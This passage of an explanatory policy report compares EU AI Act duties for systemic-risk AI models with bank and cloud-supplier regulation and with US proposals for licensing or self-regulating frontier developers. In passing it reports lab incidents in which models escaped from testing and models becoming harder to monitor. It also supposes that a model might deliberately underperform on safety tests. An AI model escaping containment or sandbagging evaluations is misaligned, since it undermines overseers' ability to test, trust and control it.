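Lawmakers have kept to this timetable. In May 2026 they reached a deal on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed several deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems to late 2027 and 2028. High-risk systems are a separate category, based on how people use a system. TechStory reported that the package did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026 marks no changes to the articles on the threshold and the designation procedure.

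The Commission now has these powers:

| Power | How it works |
|---|---|
| Request information | The AI Office can demand documents and answers |
| Evaluate a model | It can demand access, including to source code, and appoint independent experts |
| Require changes | It can order a provider to reduce a risk |
| Restrict or remove a model | It can have a provider limit sales in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model |
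| Fine a provider | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover |

A developer with annual sales of $20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to $600 million. The Commission doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous to impose one. Refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own", as the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web. The AI Office can evaluate a model directly if a provider's information is insufficient, or if the scientific panel raises an alert, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

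The power to demand access addresses a problem the EU had already faced. In 2026 it spent months seeking access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, before the company agreed in June to share it.

The AI Office still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", private discussions in which its staff raise questions and suggest improvements. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues the "first tool of choice", with the Office's formal powers reserved for cases where they are not enough. Because the dialogues are private, like bank examiners' findings, outsiders would find it hard to detect any forbearance.

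### Requests so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers in the systemic-risk tier had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

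OpenAI and Anthropic then received more specific requests. Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

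By early December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations of the two companies to begin in December or January. No fine or compulsory model evaluation had become public.

The Commission may try to avoid the dispute over incident reports by relying instead on the duty to assess risk. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to do so during internal research. Lawyers doubt this would get around the research exemption. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also presents the investigation as a test of whether the Act at all covers models that escape from testing.

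Four months is too short to tell whether the Commission is being lenient, because a careful investigation takes longer. It sent requests within weeks and rejected the first documents it received. But it has two reasons to hesitate that don't depend on the developers' conduct, and one is how few staff it has for this work. The unit responsible for the new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect, according to The Next Web, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism within Europe over the pace and resources of its enforcement.

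The other is trade. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law. A fine on an American AI developer could therefore cost European exporters far more than it cost the developer. A similar fear of harming bystanders helped HSBC avoid a trial. There is no evidence yet that the tariff threat has changed a decision about AI.

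The number of models and developers in the tier is unclear. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list and keep it current, but the Commission gives no total in its account of the enforcement powers and writes only that "most of the relevant providers" have signed the Code. Some of the 30 or so companies that received requests may offer only ordinary general-purpose models, which are outside the tier. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, and the number has probably grown a lot since.

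### Whether training compute is a good test of risk

Critics object that training compute measures how much work went into a model rather than what it can do. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the amount needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model with a dangerous ability that takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 5 × 10^24 in three years, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

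A model above the threshold stays there even after newer models far surpass it. A fixed threshold can therefore include large, outdated models, and it can also miss small, dangerous ones. G-SIB scores don't become outdated in this way because they measure each bank relative to its current rivals.

A model can also become more dangerous without extra training. Its owner might let it think for longer, give it a web browser and a code editor, or run hundreds of copies as a team. The European Commission accepts in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or their scaffolding (the software built around them).

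Defenders of the compute threshold reply that it is only a starting point. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold and remove the designation from one above it that turns out to be weak, and Article 51 requires it to update the threshold when technology makes this necessary. Developers can estimate compute before training, whereas a test can reveal a dangerous ability only once the model has it. Testing can also go wrong, as the July breach showed.

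This is a good argument for using compute as a first filter. But officials have to correct the filter, and they may leave that power unused, as FSOC has since 2014. The July 2026 text of the Act still has the original threshold of 10^25, and a designation would require a small office to defend its judgement against a company that knows far more about the model. So the presumption will probably matter much more in practice than the exceptions to it.

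### The cost to European firms

European companies have complained that the Act will hold them back. In July 2025, leaders of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause important parts of it for two years. The complaint has some merit for a European developer trying to catch up with American ones. If complying with the systemic-risk duties cost €10 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 1 percent of sales for a company with sales of €1 billion but only 0.05 percent for one with €20 billion. The duties could also discourage the smaller company from training a model large enough for them to apply.

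The tier has less effect on most European firms, because very few of them train models near 10^25 operations. A hospital or software company that uses somebody else's model doesn't take on the Article 55 duties. The rules apply to every provider that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, so a developer can't avoid them by relocating if it wants European customers. American developers account for most of the best-known models in the tier and so bear much of the cost. Mistral asked for a pause but signed the Code within weeks.

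Firms that build on these models may even benefit. They can't inspect a frontier model, and a failure in it could affect their customers. The open letter to EU leaders argues that full enforcement would help European companies. This is a prediction rather than a measured effect, and the signatories were campaigning for stricter enforcement.

The costs are uncertain too. Nobody can yet estimate them from how firms behave near the threshold, as researchers did for American banks, because so few European AI developers have come close to it. Customers in Europe could also lose out if American developers release their best models there late or not at all.

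## EU duties for AI models set against those of large banks

Large banks have more duties than AI model providers in the EU's systemic-risk tier, because bank regulators also prepare for a bank running out of money. The closest comparison is the euro area, where the European Central Bank directly supervises about 110 of the largest banking groups.

### The two regimes side by side

| Feature | Large euro-area banks | AI models with systemic risk |
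|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | A whole company and its subsidiaries | One model at a time |
| Permission to start | A banking licence | None |
| What triggers entry | A score of 130 for the G-SIB surcharge; usually €30 billion of assets for ECB supervision | Training compute above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Whether duties rise with size | Yes, the surcharge rises in steps from 1 to 3.5 percent | No, every model in the tier brings the same four duties |
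| Financial buffers | Capital, and bonds that absorb losses | None |
| Planning for failure | The bank writes a recovery plan and the authorities write a resolution plan | None |
| Inspectors on site | Yes, often for weeks or months | No, but the AI Office can demand access to a model and interview staff |
| Powers to restrict or withdraw | The ECB can limit a bank's business, stop dividends, remove managers and withdraw the licence | The Commission can restrict sales of a model or order its withdrawal or recall |
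| Maximum fine | Generally 10 percent of annual turnover | 3 percent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Supervisory staff | More than 1,000 at the ECB, plus national supervisors | About 40 in the AI safety unit, out of about 140 in the AI Office |

A large bank's capital surcharge rises with its systemic importance score, even if the bank has done nothing wrong. An AI provider has the same legal duties whether it used 10^25 operations to train a model or a hundred times as many. In practice, the work still grows with the model's abilities, because a provider that follows the Code of Practice must add safeguards when tests show a higher level of danger. The provider mostly produces those test results itself, whereas regulators set the formula for a bank's score.

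Fines look smaller for AI providers than for large banks, but not for every provider. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The €15 million limit applies to any company with sales below €500 million, so a start-up with sales of €50 million could be fined 30 percent of a year's revenue.

### What the missing buffers and plans would do

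The AI Act does not require developers to hold loss-absorbing capital or prepare a wind-down plan, as large banks must, because it addresses harm from a model's operation rather than the developer's insolvency. This is reasonable up to a point, since holding capital does not make a model safer.

However, banks must hold capital against operational risk as well as bad loans. Operational risk includes fraud, computer failures and the cost of lawsuits. An AI developer doesn't have to set anything aside for the people its models harm. Uuk reports that some members of the European Parliament want to add liability rules to the Act. Those rules could settle who owes compensation, but if a model did €5 billion of damage and its developer had €1 billion, most of the damage would still go uncompensated.

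Insolvency can also cause the kind of harm the Act is meant to prevent. A developer that can't pay salaries may lose the people who watch for misuse and protect the model's parameters from theft. The parameters are also among its most valuable assets, so creditors will want to sell them, perhaps to a buyer with weaker safeguards. The Commission could threaten a fine, but that would do little to deter a company that already can't pay its debts.

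A plan for withdrawing a model would be useful even if the developer were rich. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flawed model will cost the public €300 million if it stays on sale, while recalling it overnight would cost the businesses that depend on it €500 million because they have no replacement ready. A Commission that wanted to limit the damage would leave the model on sale. If those businesses had already tested a substitute, so that a recall cost them only €100 million, it would order the recall.

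Living wills are supposed to make the threat of closing a bank believable. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to recall models but doesn't require anyone to limit the disruption a recall would cause. The threat of a recall is therefore least believable for the models with the most customers. Recalling a model is less drastic than closing a bank, however, because the developer can go on selling its other models.

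### Where the AI duties go further

The AI tier covers a much wider range of harm than the rules for systemic banks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. A bank's systemic surcharge doesn't depend on what its borrowers do with the money. Other laws deal with money laundering and the mistreatment of customers, and they apply to small banks too.

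Testing is also more intrusive for AI models in one respect, because adversarial tests look for ways a model could hurt other people. Large European banks have to undergo simulated cyberattacks, but these check whether intruders could hurt the bank. Stress tests also measure only harm to the bank.

The AI duties also apply to products that earn nothing, such as advanced models that anyone can download for free. The Act gives outsiders a formal role in deciding which models count as systemic, through a scientific panel of 60 independent experts whose alerts can lead the Commission to designate a model. Nobody outside the official bodies has a similar role in putting a bank on the G-SIB list.

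### Forty people and a thousand

The ECB has roughly ten supervisory staff for each banking group it supervises directly, not counting the national officials on the same teams. If the AI Office's safety unit handled all 30 or so companies that received its first requests for information, it would have just over one person per company. The comparison is rough, because some of those companies are probably outside the systemic-risk tier, and a bank with hundreds of subsidiaries takes more people to examine than a developer with a few models.

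The unit is growing, but it isn't clear by how much. In July, McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. In late September, the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40 people, according to Uuk, so the 38 may have joined other units or may be largely the same people as the 40. In a report cited by Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

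Most staff in the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and the EU's cybersecurity agency supports their Commission department, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a provider's models. These could help a small team, since employees and business customers may notice a problem long before an official would think to ask about it.

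Funding may matter more than recruitment in the long run. The ECB charges banks for their supervision, so it can pay for more examiners without taking money from another public programme. The AI Act imposes no such levy on model providers, and the AI Office has to compete for a share of the EU budget.

### DORA and critical technology suppliers

Two other European regimes, both in financial regulation, start from the concern that many firms may depend on one supplier, which the AI tier does not address. The EU's regime, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage technology risk, report incidents and test their systems. It also lets regulators oversee the suppliers that the financial sector relies on most.

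The EU agencies for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets choose these suppliers together. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the process. The agencies first collect the registers in which financial firms must list their technology contracts. They then assess how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how much firms rely on the supplier for important functions, and how easily they could replace it. A supplier that looks critical can contest the label before the agencies decide.

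These tests resemble the Basel formula, but under DORA regulators also consider whether the supplier's customers are systemically important, a test with no equivalent for banks. A supplier can therefore become critical partly because G-SIBs use it.

The agencies' first list, published on November 18, 2025, has 19 suppliers. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* mentions Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms.

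One of the three agencies becomes each supplier's lead overseer, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. It can demand information, investigate, inspect premises and recommend changes. The supplier must say whether it will follow a recommendation, but it may refuse and give its reasons. If the risk is serious enough, national regulators can tell banks to suspend or end their use of the service, which is the strongest sanction but would also hurt the banks.

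The lead overseer can impose a daily penalty on a supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection. The penalty can be up to 1 percent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover and can run for up to six months. A company with annual turnover of $20 billion would pay at most about $550,000 a day, or about $100 million over six months. The maximum penalty for the same company under the AI Act is $600 million.

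The overseer may also struggle to reach the people who make the important decisions. The list includes EU subsidiaries of some American companies, but regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, according to *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026). A subsidiary in Dublin or Luxembourg may be able to sign contracts and answer letters but not redesign software that engineers maintain in Seattle.

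### The UK's critical third parties

The UK regime grew out of a similar worry about cloud computing. According to HM Treasury (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring the risk from outside suppliers in 2017 and concluded in 2021 that reliance on a few of them could threaten financial stability unless they were overseen more directly. Parliament created the legal powers in 2023. The first designations took effect on July 13, 2026, nine years after the monitoring began.

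The Treasury decides whether to designate a supplier after consulting the supplier and the regulators. Linklaters says the process takes about six months and considers it more flexible than the EU's, with indicative deadlines and more time for the supplier to respond. The regulators can also recommend that the Treasury remove a designation.

The Treasury first designated the European arms of four cloud providers, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, as critical third parties. On November 17 it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, whose products include investment software, market data and payment services. It expects the number of designated firms to remain small, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

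The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly oversee these suppliers. The suppliers must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* compares to the high-level principles for financial firms. They must also rehearse severe disruptions, assess themselves, and report incidents in stages to the regulators and the firms affected. The regulators can order a review by an outside specialist, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

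Unlike their EU counterparts, the UK regulators can make binding rules for a supplier. They can criticise it publicly or bar it from serving financial firms, but they can't fine it. They have not yet settled who will pay for this oversight and are taking views until January 19, 2027, on how to recover the cost, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

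The UK rules also come closest of any of these regimes to requiring a living will. A critical supplier must have arrangements for ending a service in an orderly way and, where relevant, transferring it to someone else. That would help a bank whose supplier had gone bankrupt, but the supplier doesn't have to hold capital to keep the service going while customers move. The duty also covers only services that are systemic for finance. The UK Treasury specifies in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* that oversight does not extend to a supplier's wider operations.

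### Frontier developers on the two lists

In early December 2026, neither list included a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although banks use both companies' models. Both regimes cover the cloud businesses of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models.

Oversight of cloud providers gives some indirect coverage of specialist AI developers, because banks can buy Anthropic's models through Amazon's or Google's cloud and OpenAI's through Microsoft's. An overseer can ask whether the cloud provider would keep the service running through a power cut. It has much less power over a developer that changes or retires a model, or releases an update that introduces errors.

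A bank may not know how much it depends on an AI developer. Suppose 100 banks buy fraud-detection software for payments from ten vendors, with ten banks using each, and eight of the vendors rely on the same AI model. A fault in that model would disrupt fraud checks at 80 banks at once, even though the market looks competitive because each bank could switch to any of nine other vendors. DORA's registers can reveal this pattern only if they also list the vendors' own suppliers.

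British figures suggest the dependence is already substantial. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53 percent of financial firms' "high-materiality" systems, the ones that matter most to their business, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). The figure doesn't measure how concentrated the suppliers are, which matters because depending on two developers would be much more worrying than depending on fifty.

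Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted the government to move faster. In January 2026 it recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Treasury has designated the big cloud providers. A designation takes about six months, so the Treasury could add a specialist AI developer by then only if the process were already well advanced.

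The EU, too, may bring specialist AI developers under DORA oversight. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials said they expected these developers to eventually meet DORA's criteria but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, also indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, which DORA allows suppliers to do voluntarily.

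AI companies probably want a systemic label under DORA because it is far less burdensome than the one MetLife went to court to escape. DORA doesn't require extra capital, and official oversight may help a supplier sell to cautious banks. Those banks could read the label as a sign of quality, although they remain legally responsible for the risks of using the supplier. The companies' interest is therefore weak evidence that they would welcome heavier regulation, and Andries may have been describing only a few of them.

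### Different meanings of "systemic"

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that critical suppliers "can introduce new forms of systemic risk", as quoted in International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. The Commission uses nearly the same words for a model that could help someone build a weapon. Three invented developers show how far apart the two ideas are:

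| Developer | AI Act's systemic-risk tier | DORA and the UK regime |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model with 10^26 operations but has no financial customers | In | Out |
| Trained a model with 10^24 operations that checks payments at most large banks | Out, unless the Commission designates it | Probably in |
| Trained a model with 10^26 operations that many hospitals rely on, and is close to bankruptcy | In, because of its training compute | Out |

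DORA and the UK regime are closer to the meaning of "systemic" in bank regulation, because they are based on how the financial system would be affected if a company stopped doing its job. Like the Basel formula, they take account of whether substitutes are available, and DORA's inspections resemble those of bank supervisors. But they address interrupted services, whatever the cause, and not the losses that a bankrupt developer would impose on its lenders. They also cover only the financial sector, so neither protects the hospitals in the last row.

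Like the rules for global systemically important banks, the AI Act uses a number to identify the most important cases in advance and gives officials some room to correct the result. But its idea of harm is closer to that in the rules for dangerous products. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, adds another test, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. Uuk reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under that law.

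A developer could fall under all of these European regimes and face heavier rules under each. But none of them requires it to hold enough money to survive a bad year, or determines who would take over its models if it failed. In that case, a European government would have to choose between ordinary bankruptcy and a rescue improvised within the EU's limits on state aid.

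## US proposals to designate, license or jointly police frontier developers

US federal law has no equivalent of the EU's systemic-risk tier, but people have proposed several ways to create one. Officials could designate the most important developers, as the Financial Stability Oversight Council does with financial companies. An agency could require developers to get a licence, as banks must. Or developers could run their own regulator under government supervision, as American stockbrokers do. The last idea attracted the most interest from developers and the Treasury in 2026.

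### A council for technology companies

Werbach and Zaring propose a body modeled fairly closely on FSOC. Federal technology regulators would form a Technology Stability Oversight Council and meet regularly to look for systemic risks. They would identify "systemically important network institutions" by the factors financial regulators use, including a firm's size, its debts, its connections to other firms and how easily customers could replace it. Designated firms would face closer scrutiny.

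The council would need several factors because size alone can be a poor measure of systemic importance. At the start of 2021, the video-conferencing company Zoom had about 4,400 employees and $2.65 billion of revenue. It was far smaller than Google or Amazon, but many schools and offices could hardly have worked without it.

Zoom also suggests that designation could come too late. Schools and offices came to depend on it within weeks in early 2020. FSOC's 2026 proposal would generally allow 180 days to deal with a risk before designating a company, and a technology council working at that pace would have designated Zoom months after it became essential.

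The council would also start with less support than FSOC has. The Federal Reserve supervises any company that FSOC designates, but no US agency supervises technology companies in general. Even with the Fed's support, FSOC has not designated a company since 2014.

These factors mostly measure dependence, so the council, like regulators under DORA, could miss a developer with a dangerous model and few customers.

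### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating AI companies, rather than the models themselves, to address the dangers those models pose. Special rules would apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, or on computing. They estimated that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems.

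Their main target is the training-compute threshold. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month OpenAI introduced o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

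Training compute is also getting harder to count. Developers restart failed training runs from an earlier point, and it isn't obvious whether the wasted compute should count. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all of its compute might count as training. A model above the threshold could invent a more efficient design for a model that falls below it. Legislators could settle these questions, but states might settle them differently, and developers would look for the most convenient answer.

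A company's accounts already record much of its spending. Rules for a company can also cover conduct that isn't tied to any one model, such as how it protects its research secrets or watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. A law that applied to everything a large developer does would avoid the dispute in the EU over whether its reporting duty covers unreleased models.

However, spending is an even less direct measure of danger than training compute. With a threshold of $1 billion a year, the rules could cover a company that spent $3 billion on self-driving cars, unless the law excluded it, but would not cover one that spent $200 million copying a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also did not specify what covered companies would have to do, so their trigger could be used for anything from light disclosure rules to strict controls.

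### A tier for systemically important laboratories

Mehta proposes detailed duties and would designate a laboratory a Systemically Important AI Institution based on its models' capabilities, its share of computing or the number of other systems that depend on it. The designation has no numerical threshold, but thresholds do apply to the Effective Compute-at-Risk score (training compute × autonomy × reach) of each model that a laboratory uses internally.

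Mehta's worked example is an invented model that a designated laboratory uses as a research assistant:

| Factor | Best estimate | Cautious estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | The laboratory disclosed it |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.85 | The model uses many tools and works on long tasks, but can't deploy code by itself |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.25 | About 400 researchers use it, but its output feeds into production software |
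| Score | 3.15 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^25 | |

Officials use the cautious estimate, which puts the model in the top tier (5 × 10^25 and above). That estimate is high partly because the laboratory hasn't fully disclosed which tools the model can use. If better information lowered the cautious estimates to 0.75 for autonomy and 0.20 for reach, the score would fall to 4.5 × 10^25 and the model would leave the top tier, so the laboratory has a reason to disclose more.

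The model must also pass two other tests, and it fails both. One counts the hours that experts have spent attacking it, giving less weight to testers who lack independence or full access. The laboratory's own team worked 1,200 hours, which count as 360. Outside contractors add 196 weighted hours and a national AI safety institute adds 32, for a total of 588, below the minimum of 1,000. The other test measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The model scores 0.62, below the required 0.75.

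The laboratory must therefore isolate the model further from outside networks and cut its link to production software until an independent audit. It can't give the model more users or tools, and it must arrange more independent testing. The thresholds are illustrative, but the example shows how a score could lead to specific restrictions without an official having to argue for each one.

The scores would be easier to manipulate than a bank's capital ratio. Internal testing counts at 30 percent, so a developer could meet the 1,000-hour minimum with about 3,300 hours of internal testing and no outside testers. Ten employees could do that in two months. Mehta would discount repeated tests of the same weaknesses, which would make this harder.

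Like G-SIB scores, these scores are relative, so none of them would change if every laboratory doubled the autonomy of its models. To address this, Mehta proposes a separate index of how fast the whole sector is advancing. The rules would tighten when progress surges and relax when it slows. The index combines the same scores with results from tests of dangerous abilities.

No US agency has the power to impose this scheme. Mehta suggests a voluntary pilot in which one part of the Commerce Department collects reports and another, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates models. Mehta also concedes that the comparison with banks is inexact in several ways. Capabilities don't appear on a balance sheet that an auditor can check, and no central bank could step in if a dangerous system spread, so the scores could give false reassurance.

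### FSOC and the debts of AI companies

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, FSOC can designate an AI developer only if the company is "predominantly engaged in financial activities", meaning that finance accounts for at least 85 percent of its revenue or its assets. A company with $20 billion of revenue, roughly OpenAI's annual rate in late 2025, would need to earn $17 billion from finance to meet the revenue test. OpenAI mostly sells subscriptions and access to its models. A separate clause stops companies from arranging their business to evade the law, but it applies only to their financial activities.

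FSOC can still examine the firms that lend to AI companies. In January 2026 four Democratic senators, led by Elizabeth Warren, asked it to do so in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). They wanted FSOC's new AI working group to formally investigate AI-related debt, and the Treasury's Office of Financial Research to compel lenders to hand over data. They asked FSOC to then use its existing powers and recommend further steps to regulators and Congress, but they didn't ask it to designate any firm.

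The letter cites a forecast that AI and large technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion on data centres by 2028 but have only $1.4 trillion of their own money for it. Private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, could provide $800 billion of the rest. The companies also depend on one another. The chipmaker Nvidia owns a stake in CoreWeave, which borrows money to fill data centres with Nvidia's chips. OpenAI has agreed to pay CoreWeave $22 billion for computing and received $350 million of CoreWeave's shares as part of the deal. If customers spent less on AI than expected, several of these companies could get into financial trouble at the same time, and their lenders would share the losses.

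This is systemic importance in the banking sense. An investigation might lead regulators to limit how much banks and insurers can lend to AI companies, so that a developer's collapse would do less harm to others. The investigation wouldn't restrict a developer's models, however dangerous they were.

### Licences for companies and for releases

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would have required companies to get a licence from a new independent body to develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have had to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents, and the body could have audited it.

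The two senators followed this in 2025 with a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar developers from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The requirement is closer to compulsory testing than to licensing, because developers must take part but don't need to pass.

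Neither proposal had become law by September 2026, when Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers were far from a consensus. By then, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

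A developer that needs a licence must wait for the agency's approval before selling a model. If the agency has only a power to block, the model goes on sale unless the agency finds a problem and acts in time. A small, overworked agency would delay many releases under licensing, and would miss many problems if it had only a power to block.

It also matters whether the company or the model needs permission. Revoking a large developer's licence could cut off every business that relied on its models, so a threat to do so would be hard to believe, like the EU's threat to recall a popular model. Blocking a model's release would cost the developer money but wouldn't cut off existing customers, because nobody depends on the model yet.

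Checks before release would come too late for an incident like the July breach, which happened during testing. A permit for each training run would come earlier, but officials would have no finished model to test, so they would have to judge the developer's precautions. Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and pause AI until the government has created a new cabinet agency, according to Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*.

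### A brokers' regulator as the model

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The industry funds it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. Most brokers must belong to FINRA to stay in business. FINRA can fine or expel a member, which can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. This arrangement is called supervised self-regulation.

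In Lawfare in April 2026, Mark Thomas proposed a regulator for AI companies with compulsory membership, legal authority and a government supervisor. The companies already have a voluntary body, the Frontier Model Forum, but it has no legal authority or government supervisor. Every major American laboratory except xAI belonged to it when Thomas wrote.

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Days later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Thomas then filled in many of the details in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026).

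| | Hassabis | Treasury plan, as reported in July | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers whose models reach set scores on benchmarks | Leading AI developers | Developers with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations |
| Testing | Voluntary review up to 30 days before release, later a condition of sale in the US | Not settled | Compulsory, including for models used only inside the company |
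| Who pays | Mostly the industry | Not settled | Companies that provide computing |
| Supervisor | The federal government | SEC | A new agency built around CAISI |

Hassabis's proposal starts as the lightest but could become very strict. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model from any country would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development. He expects the "Frontier Lab" label to carry prestige, which would give developers a reason to qualify for it. But a developer that didn't want the label could train its model to do badly on the benchmarks, or a model might deliberately underperform on a test.

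Thomas focuses on how to make an industry body do its job. The supervisor could order it to write a rule, for example on protecting models from theft, by a set deadline. If the body missed the deadline or wrote a weak rule, the supervisor could impose its own, which would give developers a reason to write an acceptable rule themselves. Board members from outside the industry would outnumber industry members by two or three, and each new independent member would need support from both groups.

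*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but disagreed about Washington's role. They had a practical reason to want settled rules, since the government had just held up releases by Anthropic and OpenAI on short notice.

Officials circulated a draft executive order to create the body proposed in the Treasury plan, but the order then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." Gadinis still listed the plan among the live proposals that week, though by then it put a Treasury official in charge instead of the SEC.

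Senate Majority Leader John Thune was more open to rules for frontier models (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). He later said that Trump was "not really dug in" against them (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Hassabis had hoped the new body would be working by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely. Thomas's full version would need an act of Congress.

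### The record of self-regulation in finance

Self-regulation in finance has lasted because the government kept taking a larger part in it. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Congress gave stock exchanges wide powers to regulate themselves in 1934, while the SEC was supposed to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", as its chairman William O. Douglas put it. Congress soon extended the system to brokers outside the exchanges. By 1975 the system's weaknesses were clear enough that Congress gave the SEC much more power to approve, change and enforce the rules.

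Even then, the industry body sometimes protected its members. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police Nasdaq dealers who had coordinated the prices they quoted to investors. Government supervision can also fail. Examiners from both the SEC and the industry body visited Bernard Madoff's firm for years without discovering his fraud.

Self-regulation looks workable in finance when the government watches it closely and steps in after failures. Self-regulation by AI developers would probably also become stricter after its first big failure. Learning this way is worse if the failure is a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon, because that harm is harder to repair than investors' losses.

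An AI regulator would also have far fewer members than FINRA, which oversees thousands of brokers and can expel one without much effect on the others' customers. If the AI body had only five to ten members, expelling one could disrupt a large part of the economy. Members might also go easy on a rival because they expect the same treatment later. Thomas thinks competition would have the opposite effect, since each developer would want strict enforcement of the rules that burden its rivals most.

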